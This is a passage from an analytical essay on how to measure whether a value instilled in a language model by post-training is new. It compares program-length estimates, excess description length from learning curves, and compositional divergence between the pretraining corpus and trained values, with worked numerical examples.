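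The cost is easy to estimate. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured how well open models compress a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers in several languages. Qwen3-8B-Base needed 2.868 bits for an average token, which held 33.80 bits of ordinary text. That is a rate of

2.868 / 33.80 × 8 ≈ 0.68 bits per byte,

and in English a byte is nearly always one character. An older measurement in *LLMZip* (2023) found 0.71 bits per character for simplified English text. A paragraph of 1,500 characters, which is enough for a careful account of a value with a few examples, would then cost about 1,000 bits.

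Unusual ideas in dense prose will take more bits. When Rinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite its maths solutions as briefly as possible, the text shrank to a quarter of its length but the compressed size only halved, so each character took about twice as many bits. At that rate the paragraph takes about 2,000 bits. With 3,704 bits for the code, the whole program is between 4,700 and 5,700 bits.

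The program that took Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on grade-school maths was 4,358 bits long. So a newly invented value could take about as many bits to install as a skill covered by many textbooks in the pretraining corpus. The rule "When you help someone make something, leave the last step to them" would take even fewer. It has 65 characters, which is less than 100 bits at either rate, although short texts tend to take somewhat more bits per character because the model has less context for its predictions.

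The estimate assumes that the base model would act on the paragraph in new dilemmas, but nobody knows how high a δ it would reach. A paragraph might produce 80% agreement but fail in the hard cases, where the value conflicts with another in a way the writer never considered. Those cases could require far more bits than the paragraph contains.

The program can also use the paragraph to train the model, which addresses the objection that a prompt only gets the model to simulate the value, not to hold it. In a technique called context distillation, the program has the model answer thousands of questions with the paragraph in view, then trains it to give the same answers without the paragraph. The program has to store only the paragraph and some extra code, because the model writes the training examples itself. If the training works, getting the model to hold the value takes little more information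 than getting it to simulate the value.

A defender of the measure can accept all this and consistently say that a value which fits in a paragraph isn't new, since pretraining supplied everything except the paragraph. But the measure then rates values with no pattern to describe, such as the 1,000 coin tosses, as the most novel. A moral idea that had never occurred to anyone would count as less new than a table of arbitrary preferences if someone could explain the idea in a few sentences. Most people who ask whether a trained value is new would want the opposite ranking.

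Comparing how much information a task takes with the model and without it doesn't help either. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model contains about a task as the difference between these two amounts, though they can't measure it, because finding a short program that performs the task without a model is too hard. For values, the difference would always be enormous, because a program without a language model would need some way to read dilemmas about weddings, wills and faulty boilers before it could apply any value to them. That would take about the same amount of information for an ancient value as for an invented one.

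### Comparing with control values

One possible fix is to compare each value with invented ones that take equally long to state. A control for honesty might be "Be exact about quantities but vague about dates, except with people who have travelled to see you." An experimenter would write statements of equal length for honesty and, say, 50 controls, along with a set of dilemmas for each. They would then look for the shortest program that brings the base model to 90% agreement with each value.

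If pretraining supplied only the language, honesty should take about as many bits to install as the controls. If it also supplied a rich concept of honesty, the model should be able to judge cases that the statement doesn't mention, such as whether a magician is lying. Suppose the statement alone brings the model to 90% agreement for honesty but only to 75% for a typical control, which then needs another 3,000 bits of examples to catch up. Those 3,000 bits would be an estimate of what pretraining contributed beyond the meaning of the words. A trained value would count as new if it took as many bits to install as the controls. Every program uses the same code, so the code's length cancels out of the comparison.

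Nobody seems to have run this comparison. One of several difficulties would be defining "equally long". A statement of honesty consists of familiar phrases, so it takes fewer bits to encode than a control statement with the same number of characters. If the two were matched by characters, this saving would count as part of pretraining's contribution. Matching them by bits would remove the saving, but the honesty statement could then be longer and probably clearer than the control.

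The controls may also be hard to install for reasons unrelated to their novelty. A rule with an exception for people who have travelled requires the model to keep track of who has travelled, and a small model may fail to do this. The experimenter would have to check that the model answers correctly when asked directly what each rule requires, and drop the rules it can't apply. Dropping the hardest controls makes the controls as a group appear to need less information, so the result will depend on how many are dropped.

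A made-up value also has no independent answer for cases its inventor didn't foresee. When people argue about whether a magician lies, they can draw on a long shared practice of calling things lies. For the control, the inventor has to decide, and the decision may be arbitrary. Part of the extra information needed to install the control would then be information about these arbitrary decisions. To avoid this, one could use only dilemmas on which several readers of the value's statement agree, but in those dilemmas the statement largely determines the answer and a rich concept matters least.

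Finally, the experiment compares only upper limits on program length, because the search may miss the shortest program for a value. If the best program found for honesty has 3,000 bits and the best found for a control has 6,000, the shortest program for the control might still have 2,000. Spending the same effort on every value makes this less likely, and using 50 controls makes it less likely that the search missed a short program for all of them. But a person who has known about honesty since childhood can think of good examples of it and will write better prompts for it than for a rule about dates and travellers. Automating the search would only partly remove that advantage, since a language model that writes the prompts has learned about honesty from much the same text.

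## What the learning curve shows

The length of the shortest known program for a value depends on how well someone has searched for one. Another way to count the bits is to watch a model learn the value from examples. Its predictions are poor at first and improve as it learns, and an experimenter can convert the errors into a number of bits. How that number grows with the amount of training data may also show whether training selected the value or constructed it.

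The number of examples is a poor measure by itself. A thousand examples that make the same point may teach a model little more than the first one did. The number needed also varies between models. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes experiments in which several models were trained to take on personas. A fixed set of dataset sizes, such as 10, 20 and 40 examples, could have been too small for one model and more than enough for another. So for each pair of model and persona, the experimenters looked for the smallest number of examples that pushed the trait score past each of 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

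Counting the bits that training writes into the network has a similar problem. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained small add-on networks and compressed each one as far as they could while keeping 90% of the gain from training. Tagging financial data took the fewest bits on six of seven base models, but on Qwen2.5-7B maths took fewer. Surprisingly, keeping the gain in maths took more bits with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in maths, than with Qwen2.5-7B (1.03 against 0.41 for each number in the add-on). The add-on has about 40 million numbers, so even the lower figure comes to about 17 million bits, which could be far more than it would take to send someone the training examples.

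### Sending the answers one at a time

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, base their measure on sending the examples, using a method called prequential coding. They explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice has a set of questions with their answers and has trained a model on them, while Bob has only the questions. Both have the same base model and have agreed on every detail of how to train it.

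Alice encodes the first answer using the base model's predictions. If the model gives that answer probability *P*, she needs about log₂(1/*P*) bits, which is also the model's loss on the example. Bob decodes the answer with his own copy of the model. They then each train their copy on the answer in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next answer. By the end, Bob has all the answers and can reproduce Alice's trained model, although she never sent him any weights.

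Some of Alice's bits may have taught the model nothing. If the answers depend partly on chance, even a fully trained model will fail to predict them perfectly. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the answers would have cost if the final model had encoded them, and call the remainder excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the final model's average loss on new questions of the same kind. If the losses on three examples are 1, 0.6 and 0.2 bits and *L* is 0.1 bits, EDL is 1.8 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.5 bits. EDL is roughly the area between the curve of the loss during training and a horizontal line at *L*. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains this for a closely related measure.

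The model may go through the examples many times, but only the first pass adds to the sum, because after that Bob already has the answers. To see how EDL changes with the amount of data, an experimenter has to repeat the training with different numbers of examples and measure the final loss each time.

Unlike task complexity, EDL measures only the information one training method took from one set of examples, so an experimenter can calculate it from a training log and a test, without a search. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) object that EDL cannot measure a model's complexity from the training alone because it needs a test set. They subtract the final model's loss on the training examples instead of its loss on the test set. For values, the test set is an advantage, because a model that has only memorised the right answers to 500 dilemmas has not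 acquired a disposition.

### What different kinds of learning cost

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases, starting with random answers. If each answer is picked at random from *k* possibilities, encoding it takes log₂ *k* bits, however many answers the model has already seen. The final model does no better on new questions, so EDL is zero regardless of how much the model is trained.

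Whether an arbitrary pattern counts as random depends on the test. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a model must be frank or tactful about each of 1,000 topics. If the test dilemmas cover the same topics, the model can learn up to 1,000 bits that help it predict the answers. If every test dilemma is about a new topic with its own coin toss, EDL is zero. So before measuring a value, the experimenter has to decide how far it should extend.

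A single example can eliminate many possibilities at once. Suppose a base model assigns equal probability to 1,024 dispositions, and all but one of them lead to accepting a free upgrade on a train. If the training answer is to decline, only one disposition remains. The base model gave that answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, so encoding it takes 10 bits, even though the question has only two possible answers.

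Such answers must be rare, because this question supplies only about 0.01 bits when averaged over the answers the base model expects. No yes-or-no question can supply more than one bit on average. Donoway and colleagues state at one point that a label with little entropy, or uncertainty, can carry all the information needed to identify a rule. That is wrong as a claim about averages, because the average information a label gives about a rule cannot exceed the label's own entropy. An answer written out in full can take many more forms than yes or no, so a single one could well be enough to identify a character.

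Other tasks have many parts that a model must learn separately. Suppose there are *K* concepts, each example involves one of them at random, and the model knows a concept after meeting it once. If knowing a concept saves Δ bits each time it comes up, then

EDL / *n* ≈ (*K*Δ / *n*) × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) e^(−*n*/*K*)].

This difference rises until *n* is about 1.79 times *K*, where it reaches about 0.30Δ, and then falls. When the model has trained on only a few concepts, its loss on most new questions is still high. Its final loss is then nearly as high as its earlier losses, so the difference is small. Once it has trained on most of the concepts, its final loss is low and the difference is larger.

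Models also have to learn the format of an answer, such as starting with "The answer is", and they usually learn this quickly whatever the task. EDL per example may therefore fall at first, as the model learns the format, and rise later, as it learns the substance. An experimenter who stops too early would see only the fall. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the answer that matters, or teaching the format beforehand.

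### Falling and rising curves

Donoway and colleagues use these cases to derive a way to tell elicitation from teaching. Under elicitation, EDL per example falls steadily as the data grows, because the first examples show the model which of its abilities to use and later ones add little. Under teaching, EDL per example may rise for a while as the model acquires the parts it lacked. Total EDL is also much larger, relative to the improvement in performance, than under elicitation.

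The companion study, *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026), tested this on real models with tasks covering arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example gave a model a large share of its maximum performance.

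These results alone would leave it unclear how the experimenters knew which abilities a model already had. Two tasks can differ in many ways besides whether a model learned them in pretraining. For example, a task might produce a rising curve just because it is harder.

The companion study addressed this by changing what the model knew while keeping the task the same. According to Donoway and colleagues, the experimenters first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then measured EDL on the target task. The prior training turned a rising curve into a falling one and cut the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is the best evidence that the curve's shape depends on what the model has already learned. In another check, the experimenters shuffled the labels at random, and EDL fell almost to zero, as it should when there is nothing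 to learn.

Donoway and colleagues also found that small add-on networks could absorb less on elicited tasks than on taught ones. Performance dropped markedly once EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter on elicited tasks, but only above about 1 bit per parameter on taught tasks. It is odd that the limit depends on what the model knew beforehand, and they leave the reason open.

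### Two ways to learn from dilemmas

A worked example shows what these curves might look like for values. Each training example is a dilemma with two options, labeled with the option the value requires. The learner is ideal, meaning it draws every valid conclusion from each label and never forgets.

In the selection case, the base model can already express 1,024 dispositions and assigns them equal probability. Each dilemma splits the remaining dispositions evenly, so each answer halves their number and has a loss of 1 bit. After ten answers, one disposition is left, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The loss on every later answer is zero, so the final loss is zero. EDL is therefore 10 bits for any *n* of ten or more, and EDL per example is 10/*n* bits.

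In the case of construction, the value consists of 40 independent rules, and each rule decides the answer to one fortieth of the dilemmas. The base model has no idea what any of the rules requires. The first dilemma under a rule costs 1 bit and later ones under the same rule cost nothing. If the dilemmas come in random order, the chance that a particular rule has not come up after *n* of them is

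*r* = (39/40)ⁿ.

On average, the model has then met 40 × (1 − *r*) rules and paid 1 bit for each. A new dilemma falls under an unfamiliar rule with probability *r*, so the final loss is *r* bits. This gives

EDL = 40 × (1 − *r*) − *n* × *r*.

With 10 examples, *r* is 0.776, so EDL is 8.95 − 7.76 = 1.18 bits, or 0.12 bits per example. The other values are in the table. It takes 171 examples on average for all 40 rules to appear at least once.

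| Examples | Selection: EDL | Selection: per example | Construction: final loss | Construction: EDL | Construction: per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 1.00 | 0.776 | 1.2 bits | 0.12 |
| 40 | 10 bits | 0.25 | 0.363 | 10.9 bits | 0.27 |
| 80 | 10 bits | 0.13 | 0.132 | 24.2 bits | 0.30 |
| 171 | 10 bits | 0.06 | 0.013 | 37.2 bits | 0.22 |

An experimenter who measured EDL only at 40 examples could barely tell the two cases apart, but measurements at 10 and 80 examples would separate them easily.

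Even in this ideal case, the selection curve doesn't fall from the start. After nine answers, two dispositions remain, and they disagree about the next dilemma, so the final loss is still 1 bit, the same as at the start, and EDL is 9 − 9 × 1 = 0. EDL stays at zero for the first nine examples and jumps to 10 bits at the tenth. EDL per example falls only after that. A real model would learn less abruptly, but a rise over the first few examples is not enough to show construction.

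The two cases also differ in probability as well as structure. Forty independent rules with two possibilities each allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, so the constructed value was far less probable to begin with than the selected one. To hold probability fixed, suppose instead that a value consists of ten such rules. There are again 1,024 equally likely combinations, and learning the right one again takes 10 bits in total, but EDL per example now rises from 0.10 with one example to 0.32 with 16 before falling.

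Two values that were equally probable in the base model and take the same number of bits can give curves of different shapes. The shape reflects whether learning the answer to one dilemma helps the model predict the answers to others. This depends a good deal on pretraining, since a model with a general concept of honesty can use an answer about a will to predict one about a used car. But a newly invented value can be just as unified. For example, if a model can learn from a few examples to leave the last step to the user, the curve will fall even if nobody had ever written about such an assistant.

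### Obstacles to measuring values this way

No one seems to have published a measurement of EDL for a value or a character trait. The tasks in the companion study all test capabilities. In principle, an experimenter could measure EDL for any value they can express as labelled dilemmas, but several features of the method would cause problems.

EDL depends on the training method as well as on what the model learns. Suppose an ideal learner needs one bit to learn a value, but the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, is so low that the model's loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0 over the first 100 examples. Training once on *n* of these examples gives an EDL per example of *n*/200, which rises as *n* grows. Repeating the same examples until the model gets new dilemmas right gives 1 − *n*/200, which falls, so the choice of how long to train reverses the signature.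 With all 100 examples, both methods give an EDL of 50 bits, although an ideal learner needs only one.

Donoway and colleagues think the result should depend on the training method, because some methods extract information more efficiently than others. They advise keeping the method fixed in any comparison. To find the most a model can learn from the data, they favour training until performance on held-out questions stops improving. Following this advice makes comparisons between values more reliable, but it doesn't give an absolute number of bits for any one value, and the best learning rate for one value may be poor for another.

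The order of the examples also affects EDL. If a file lists the 40 rules in turn, with two dilemmas for each, its first 40 examples cover only 20 rules, so the final loss is 0.5 bits and EDL is 20 − 40 × 0.5 = 0. In random order, EDL would be 10.9. Shuffling the file removes this bias, but individual runs will still differ by chance. The uncertainty in EDL per example shrinks roughly with the square root of *n*, so it is greatest at the start of the curve, where an experimenter would look for a rise. Averaging over many shuffled runs would reduce this uncertainty but would require more training.

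Reinforcement learning is a bigger obstacle because it rewards the model's own answers, so Alice has no labels to send. Donoway and colleagues limit their analysis to training on example answers and say that reinforcement learning and preference training need further work. Preference data does include a label for which of two answers is better, but predicting that label is a different task from giving the better answer.

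One workaround would be to have the finished assistant answer a set of dilemmas and train a fresh copy of the base model on its answers. This would measure how much information a model needs to learn the assistant's conduct by imitation. That amount could be far from what reinforcement learning supplied, since Morris and colleagues found that training the same few parameters by reward and by imitation can produce quite different gains. The measure is therefore hard to apply to reinforcement learning, which is one of the main methods developers use to instil values and is central to the dispute over whether post-training adds capabilities.

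Even with example answers, the learning curve can reflect style more than decisions. A 200-word answer about whether to report a colleague contains perhaps one bit of information about the decision and many more about phrasing. If the base model can already produce the tone, it will pick it up from a handful of examples, and the curve will fall as it does under elicitation even if the model still gets many decisions wrong. Asking for only an option letter avoids most of this problem, but then the test measures stated choices, which can differ from what a model does when it has to act.

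The base model would also need to learn to answer with a letter. Teaching this beforehand is risky because ordinary instruction data can shift a model's values, as Bhatia and colleagues found with immigration. It would be safer to teach the format with questions unrelated to values, such as which of two words is longer.

Values that matter only in unusual situations will barely affect the learning curve. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of questions lowers the average loss by only πΔ. If one conversation in 10,000 raises the possibility of switching the model off, learning to accept this every time may lower the average loss by just 0.0001 bits per conversation. The experimenter can include more of these conversations, but the result will then depend on how many.

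The definition of EDL also assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the training examples, but a value has to carry over to different kinds of situation. If a model learned perfectly from training dilemmas about money and friendship but failed to apply the value to test dilemmas about medicine, the subtraction could give a negative number of bits. It is probably better to report EDL for the areas the model trained on and to report its performance in other areas separately.

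For values, the closest equivalent to the multiplication test comes from research on midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes experiments with 10 million to 1 billion tokens of midtraining on models of up to about 100 billion parameters. Some of the models learned about a charter during midtraining and then received only ambiguous examples in fine-tuning, presumably ones that also fitted other values. These models followed the charter 90% of the time. Midtraining was less effective when it only described a behaviour and neither midtraining nor fine-tuning included a direct example of it.

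Here, too, earlier training changed what a model learned from later examples. But the percentage measures how the models behaved after fine-tuning, not how many bits they learned from the fine-tuning examples. An experimenter could measure that by running the same fine-tuning with and without the midtraining, using examples that do distinguish the charter from its rivals, and comparing the two curves. If midtraining turned a rising curve into a falling one, as prior practice did for multiplication, that would be direct evidence that EDL can detect whether a model already had the components of a value.

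## New as an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts

A model may have learned every part of a value in pretraining even if those parts never appeared together in the corpus. Any value that someone can describe in English has familiar parts, so anything new about it must be in how it combines them. On this view, how new a value is depends on its compositional distance, which is how far its combination of parts is from the combinations in the pretraining corpus.

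The definition suits values like leaving the last step to the user, an invented example that closely resembles some advice to parents and teachers. A yes-or-no search must either count each piece of similar advice as a match or ignore it, whereas a distance can show that the advice is close but not identical. Compositional distance depends on which ideas a text combines and how it combines them, unlike the distance between two embeddings.

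### Combining, exploring and transforming ideas

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argues in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that new ideas arise in three ways. In combination, someone joins familiar ideas that people had linked only indirectly, as when Macbeth describes sleep as mending a ravelled sleeve. In exploration, someone follows the rules of an accepted style to produce something new, such as another limerick. In transformation, someone changes one of the rules. Chemists who assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms could not have thought of a ring. Kekulé changed that rule when he proposed that benzene was a ring.

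Values can be new in similar ways. Comfort with having no lasting memory, another trait that Marks and colleagues think is rare in fiction, combines the calm of someone who accepts a loss with the situation of someone with amnesia. Working out what confidentiality requires of an assistant that advises both spouses in a divorce means exploring a familiar value. A rule that a promise made by one copy of a model binds every other copy may transform the idea of a promise, which normally binds only the person who made it. The rule could equally be a combination of two familiar ideas, since companies already keep promises that their employees make for them.

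Boden accepts that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, because even a trivial change of rule allows things that were impossible before. For values, the line between transformation and combination looks no sharper. Measuring compositional distance doesn't require drawing either line, because it treats every new value as a combination.

Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to knitting, the idea is imaginative even though Shakespeare had it first. Distance from a corpus measures something closer to the first kind of novelty. For example, a combination familiar to every newspaper reader today could be far from anything in talkie's pre-1931 text.

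Boden adds that a good combination needs some intelligible link between its parts, unlike marbles shaken together in a bag. A combination's distance from the corpus does not measure whether it has such a link. "Be honest on Tuesdays and thrifty near water" is probably further from anything in the corpus than most moral discoveries would be. This definition therefore has the same weakness as counting bits, by which a table of coin tosses is highly novel.

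### Atoms, compounds and divergence

The usual measure comes from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019), which tests whether a network that has learned some parts can handle new combinations of them. The paper calls the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. For example, a network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Both sets use the same atoms in different compounds.

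To compare two sets of text, one counts the atoms in each and converts the counts to shares, then does the same for the compounds. If *p*ₖ is the share of item *k* in the training set and *q*ₖ its share in the test set, the overlap between the two sets is the Chernoff coefficient:

C = sum over *k* of *p*ₖ^α × *q*ₖ^(1 − α).

The Chernoff coefficient C is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. The divergence is 1 − C. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set the exponent α to 0.5, which treats both sets alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1, because they care more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about how often it does. A good test of combination has an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and a compound divergence as high as possible.

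For values, the pretraining corpus can take the place of the training set, and the priorities that the trained model shows in its choices can take the place of the test set. Suppose a corpus contains just two statements about priorities, "honesty over comfort" and "survival over obedience", in equal numbers. Post-training then instils "honesty over survival" and "obedience over comfort", also in equal numbers. If the atoms are the four goods, each has a share of one quarter on both sides, so atom divergence is

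1 − 4 × (0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5) = 0.

No compound occurs on both sides, so compound divergence is 1. The trained value is an entirely new arrangement of entirely familiar parts.

An example with partial overlap shows how the exponent affects the result. Suppose the trained value is half "honesty over comfort" and half a compound that the corpus lacks. The compound adds nothing to the overlap, so the result depends on how common "honesty over comfort" is in the corpus. The last column gives the result if the exponent were 0.5.

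| Corpus share of "honesty over comfort" | Compound divergence (exponent 0.1) | With exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 1 in a million | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Making a compound ten times rarer reduces its contribution by about a fifth when the exponent is 0.1 and by about two thirds when it is 0.5. A rare compound therefore contributes much more than it would if contributions were proportional to frequency. This seems right for values if post-training can select a character that seldom appears in the corpus, because the character then needs to appear there, but not often.

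The same feature brings back the problem of searching for rare text. If a trained value consists of a single compound, and one document in 3 billion contains that compound, compound divergence is 0.89, but it is calculated as 1 if the search misses that document.

A real corpus also mentions far more goods than any one value involves. If it mentioned 1,000 goods equally often, the four in the example would have an atom divergence of 0.94, even though all four are familiar. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) requires only that every atom in text that people wrote appear at least once in the training set, and that condition works better here. One could also count only the passages in which two of the four goods conflict.

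### Whether distance predicts difficulty

Keysers and colleagues generated 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them, each with a matching database query. The atoms were the rules that generated the questions, and the compounds were patterns of rules applied together. The researchers trained three kinds of network on about 96,000 questions to translate questions into queries. The networks got 97% to 99% of the test questions right when the questions were divided at random, but only 15% to 19% when they were divided to maximise compound divergence, which reached about 0.7. The networks often left out part of a question, such as the adjective in "female Spanish film producer".

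Across many such divisions, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11% to 22%. The networks tested had no pretraining, however, and later experiments suggest that distance matters less than the variety of the training data, so distance may not indicate how hard a value is to instil in a language model.

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trained networks to turn sentences into logical formulas. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in training but as subjects in the test, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Small networks trained on the original kinds of sentence got 1.7% right, even with 60% more examples. Adding other kinds of noun phrase, such as "a dog eating a bone", along with plurals, new tenses and two made-up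 constructions, raised this to 92.4%. None of the added sentences used a phrase like "the cake on the plate" as its subject.

In a second set of experiments, Moisio and colleagues built 120 versions of a simpler training set, varying the number of made-up verbs and phrase types. More variety raised accuracy on a held-out combination from 0–3% to 60–90%. It also raised compound divergence, so the networks did better when divergence was greater. In Keysers and colleagues' experiments, greater divergence mostly meant that the test contained more unseen combinations. Here the test stayed the same, and divergence rose because the training data became more varied. Moisio and colleagues conclude that the measure is too vague to use as a general test of composition.

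The same thing can happen with values. In the corpus where "honesty over comfort" has a share of one half, compound divergence is 0.50. Adding passages in which honesty wins against profit, loyalty, victory and fame, until that share drops to one tenth, raises compound divergence to 0.57. Yet the expanded corpus covers many more kinds of conflict in which honesty wins, so a model trained on it should generalize more easily to putting honesty above survival.

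A compound can also be absent from the corpus but follow from what the corpus contains. If the texts consistently put honesty above comfort and comfort above survival, they imply that honesty ranks above survival, even if no text compares the two. Sixteen values in a fixed order form 120 pairs, but the 15 pairs of neighbours determine the rest. If a corpus contained only those 15 pairs, the other 105 would have a compound divergence of 1, even though they follow from the 15. Real preferences are often less consistent, so a model might not draw the inference.

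We can learn little about current models from tests of this kind. Moisio and colleagues cite work by Jabbar and colleagues (2025) in which pretrained language models had no trouble with the task about noun phrases, because their pretraining data already contained the structure. There seem to be no published scores on Keysers and colleagues' questions for the leading models of 2026. Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret, since those models' pretraining data is full of database queries and may well include the questions.

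### Whether training can produce new combinations

This definition adds much to selection only if post-training can do more than pick out combinations that the base model already used. The best evidence that it can comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or repeating the string backwards, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They taught the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply each function from its name alone. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another, rewarding only correct final answers.

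Accuracy on problems with three nested functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on those with four from 1% to 15%. The test used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning problems. After reinforcement learning on single functions, accuracy stayed near zero on problems with three or more. When Yuan and colleagues used imitation instead, repeatedly training the model on its own correct answers to the two-function problems, it never got more than 2.6% of the three-function problems right.

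On five-function problems, the trained model's lead over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, but on one- and two-function problems the lead shrank. If reinforcement learning had only made occasional successes reliable, the original model should have caught up on the five-function problems given enough attempts.

The model also seems to have learned something about combining in general. Yuan and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning that included nested string functions, but no further training on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

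Although the functions were new, nesting was already familiar, since Llama's pretraining data contains a lot of code in which one function calls another. Training may have taught the model to apply a familiar way of combining things to unfamiliar parts. *How does RL induce skill composition?* also warns that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems, and a problem with three functions is longer than one with two.

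Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, interpret reinforcement learning more conservatively. They taught copies of a small Qwen model one or both of two methods for doing arithmetic with scrambled number names: working forwards from the start of a problem, or backwards from the end. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, copies taught both methods reached at least 95% accuracy because they learned which method suited which kind of problem. Copies taught only one stalled at about 50% or 60%. No copy developed a method it hadn't been taught. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat improvement at chaining steps as a refinement of an existing method, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill, so their disagreement is partly about terminology.

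In the arithmetic experiment, the copies with both methods learned which one to use from right-or-wrong rewards alone. This may be the closest parallel to learning a value, because much of a developer's idea of good character consists in knowing when to use each disposition, such as when to be frank and when to be tactful. A base model that can be both could presumably learn when to be frank in the same way, and end up with a combination that no character in its pretraining data had shown.

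But the training has to reward combining skills. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) based a set of maths problems on Boden's three kinds of creativity. They trained Qwen models on separate skills, such as finding common factors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, then tested them on problems that need both. The gains were limited, with little or no gain on problems that need a new way of thinking. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because the training didn't reward combining the skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on maths problems joined in pairs also helped with chains of three, which supports that explanation beyond string functions.

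*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes experiments in which reinforcement learning built larger strategies from basic steps only when pretraining had organised those steps into procedures, not just exposed the model to them. How easily a model learns a new combination may therefore depend on whether pretraining taught it to combine similar things.

### What counts as a part

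The result depends largely on what counts as an atom. In the example with four goods, atom divergence was 0 because each atom was a good. An atom could instead be a good together with its role, such as "honesty wins" or "survival loses". Survival wins in the corpus but loses in the trained value, and obedience does the reverse. Only "honesty wins" and "comfort loses" occur in both, so atom divergence is 0.5 and some of the value's parts are new. If an atom is a whole priority, such as "honesty over survival", atom divergence is 1 and none of the value's parts are familiar.

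Researchers who use the measure elsewhere choose atoms to suit their data. *Subword Segmental Machine Translation* (2023) treats morphemes, the smallest meaningful pieces of words, as atoms and words as compounds. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes from a labelled set of videos as its atoms. A word like "unlocking" is a compound in the first scheme and could only be an atom in the second. The choice of atoms isn't a problem when comparing several tests built on the same ones, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether a particular value is new.

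A taxonomy of values could supply a standard list of parts. Schwartz's theory of human values has ten basic values, which Schwartz and colleagues later refined into 19. Other lists differ in length and in how they divide values, and *Mind the Gap* used 16 for its dilemmas. Schwartz counts both honesty and loyalty under benevolence, so if the ten basic values are the parts, "honesty over loyalty" becomes "benevolence over benevolence". The measure could not detect a change in how a model chooses between telling the truth and standing by a friend. These taxonomies also describe what motivates people, so they may not cover questions that people don't face, such as how to feel about being copied.

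The atoms could also be features that the model uses, rather than parts that a psychologist wrote down. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues' persona vector for "evil" breaks down into finer features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which respond to pretraining text about those things. A researcher could record which features are active together in pretraining documents and which are active together when the trained model makes a choice, then use these records to calculate the divergence. A feature that appeared only after post-training would count as a new atom, and a value that relied on it would be new in its parts as well as in their combination.

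Researchers choose how many features to look for, and a larger number tends to split broad features into narrower ones. A feature for insults might split into separate features for mockery, slurs and sarcasm. Narrower features allow more distinct combinations, so the same value would usually look more novel. Features also capture a passage's topic more readily than its priorities. A sermon that ranks honesty above survival and a thriller that ranks survival above honesty could activate mostly the same features.

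### Values that are new only in their trade-offs

Two people can care about the same things and still differ in how much of one they would give up for another. Most developers and users want an assistant that is both honest and kind, so assistants' characters often differ in how much honesty they would give up for comfort. A value could therefore combine familiar concerns and be new only in how it weighs them against each other.

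Compound divergence barely reflects such a difference. Suppose honesty takes priority over comfort in half of the conflicts between them in the corpus, and in 90% of them after training. Users would notice the change at once, but compound divergence would be only 0.03. Even if honesty took priority 99% of the time in the corpus and comfort 99% of the time in the trained model, compound divergence would be only 0.36. A preference for punctuality over symmetry would score 1 if nobody had ever compared the two.

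Treating each degree of a consideration as a separate atom can make the measure more sensitive. Suppose the comfort at stake has ten levels, from a moment's embarrassment to lasting grief, and each level comes up equally often. The corpus favours honesty up to level 3 and comfort from level 4, while the trained model favours honesty up to level 8. If the atoms ignore the levels, the corpus favours honesty 30% of the time and the model 80% of the time, which gives a compound divergence of 0.05. If each level is a separate atom, the same corpus and model agree on only five of the ten levels, and the divergence is 0.50.

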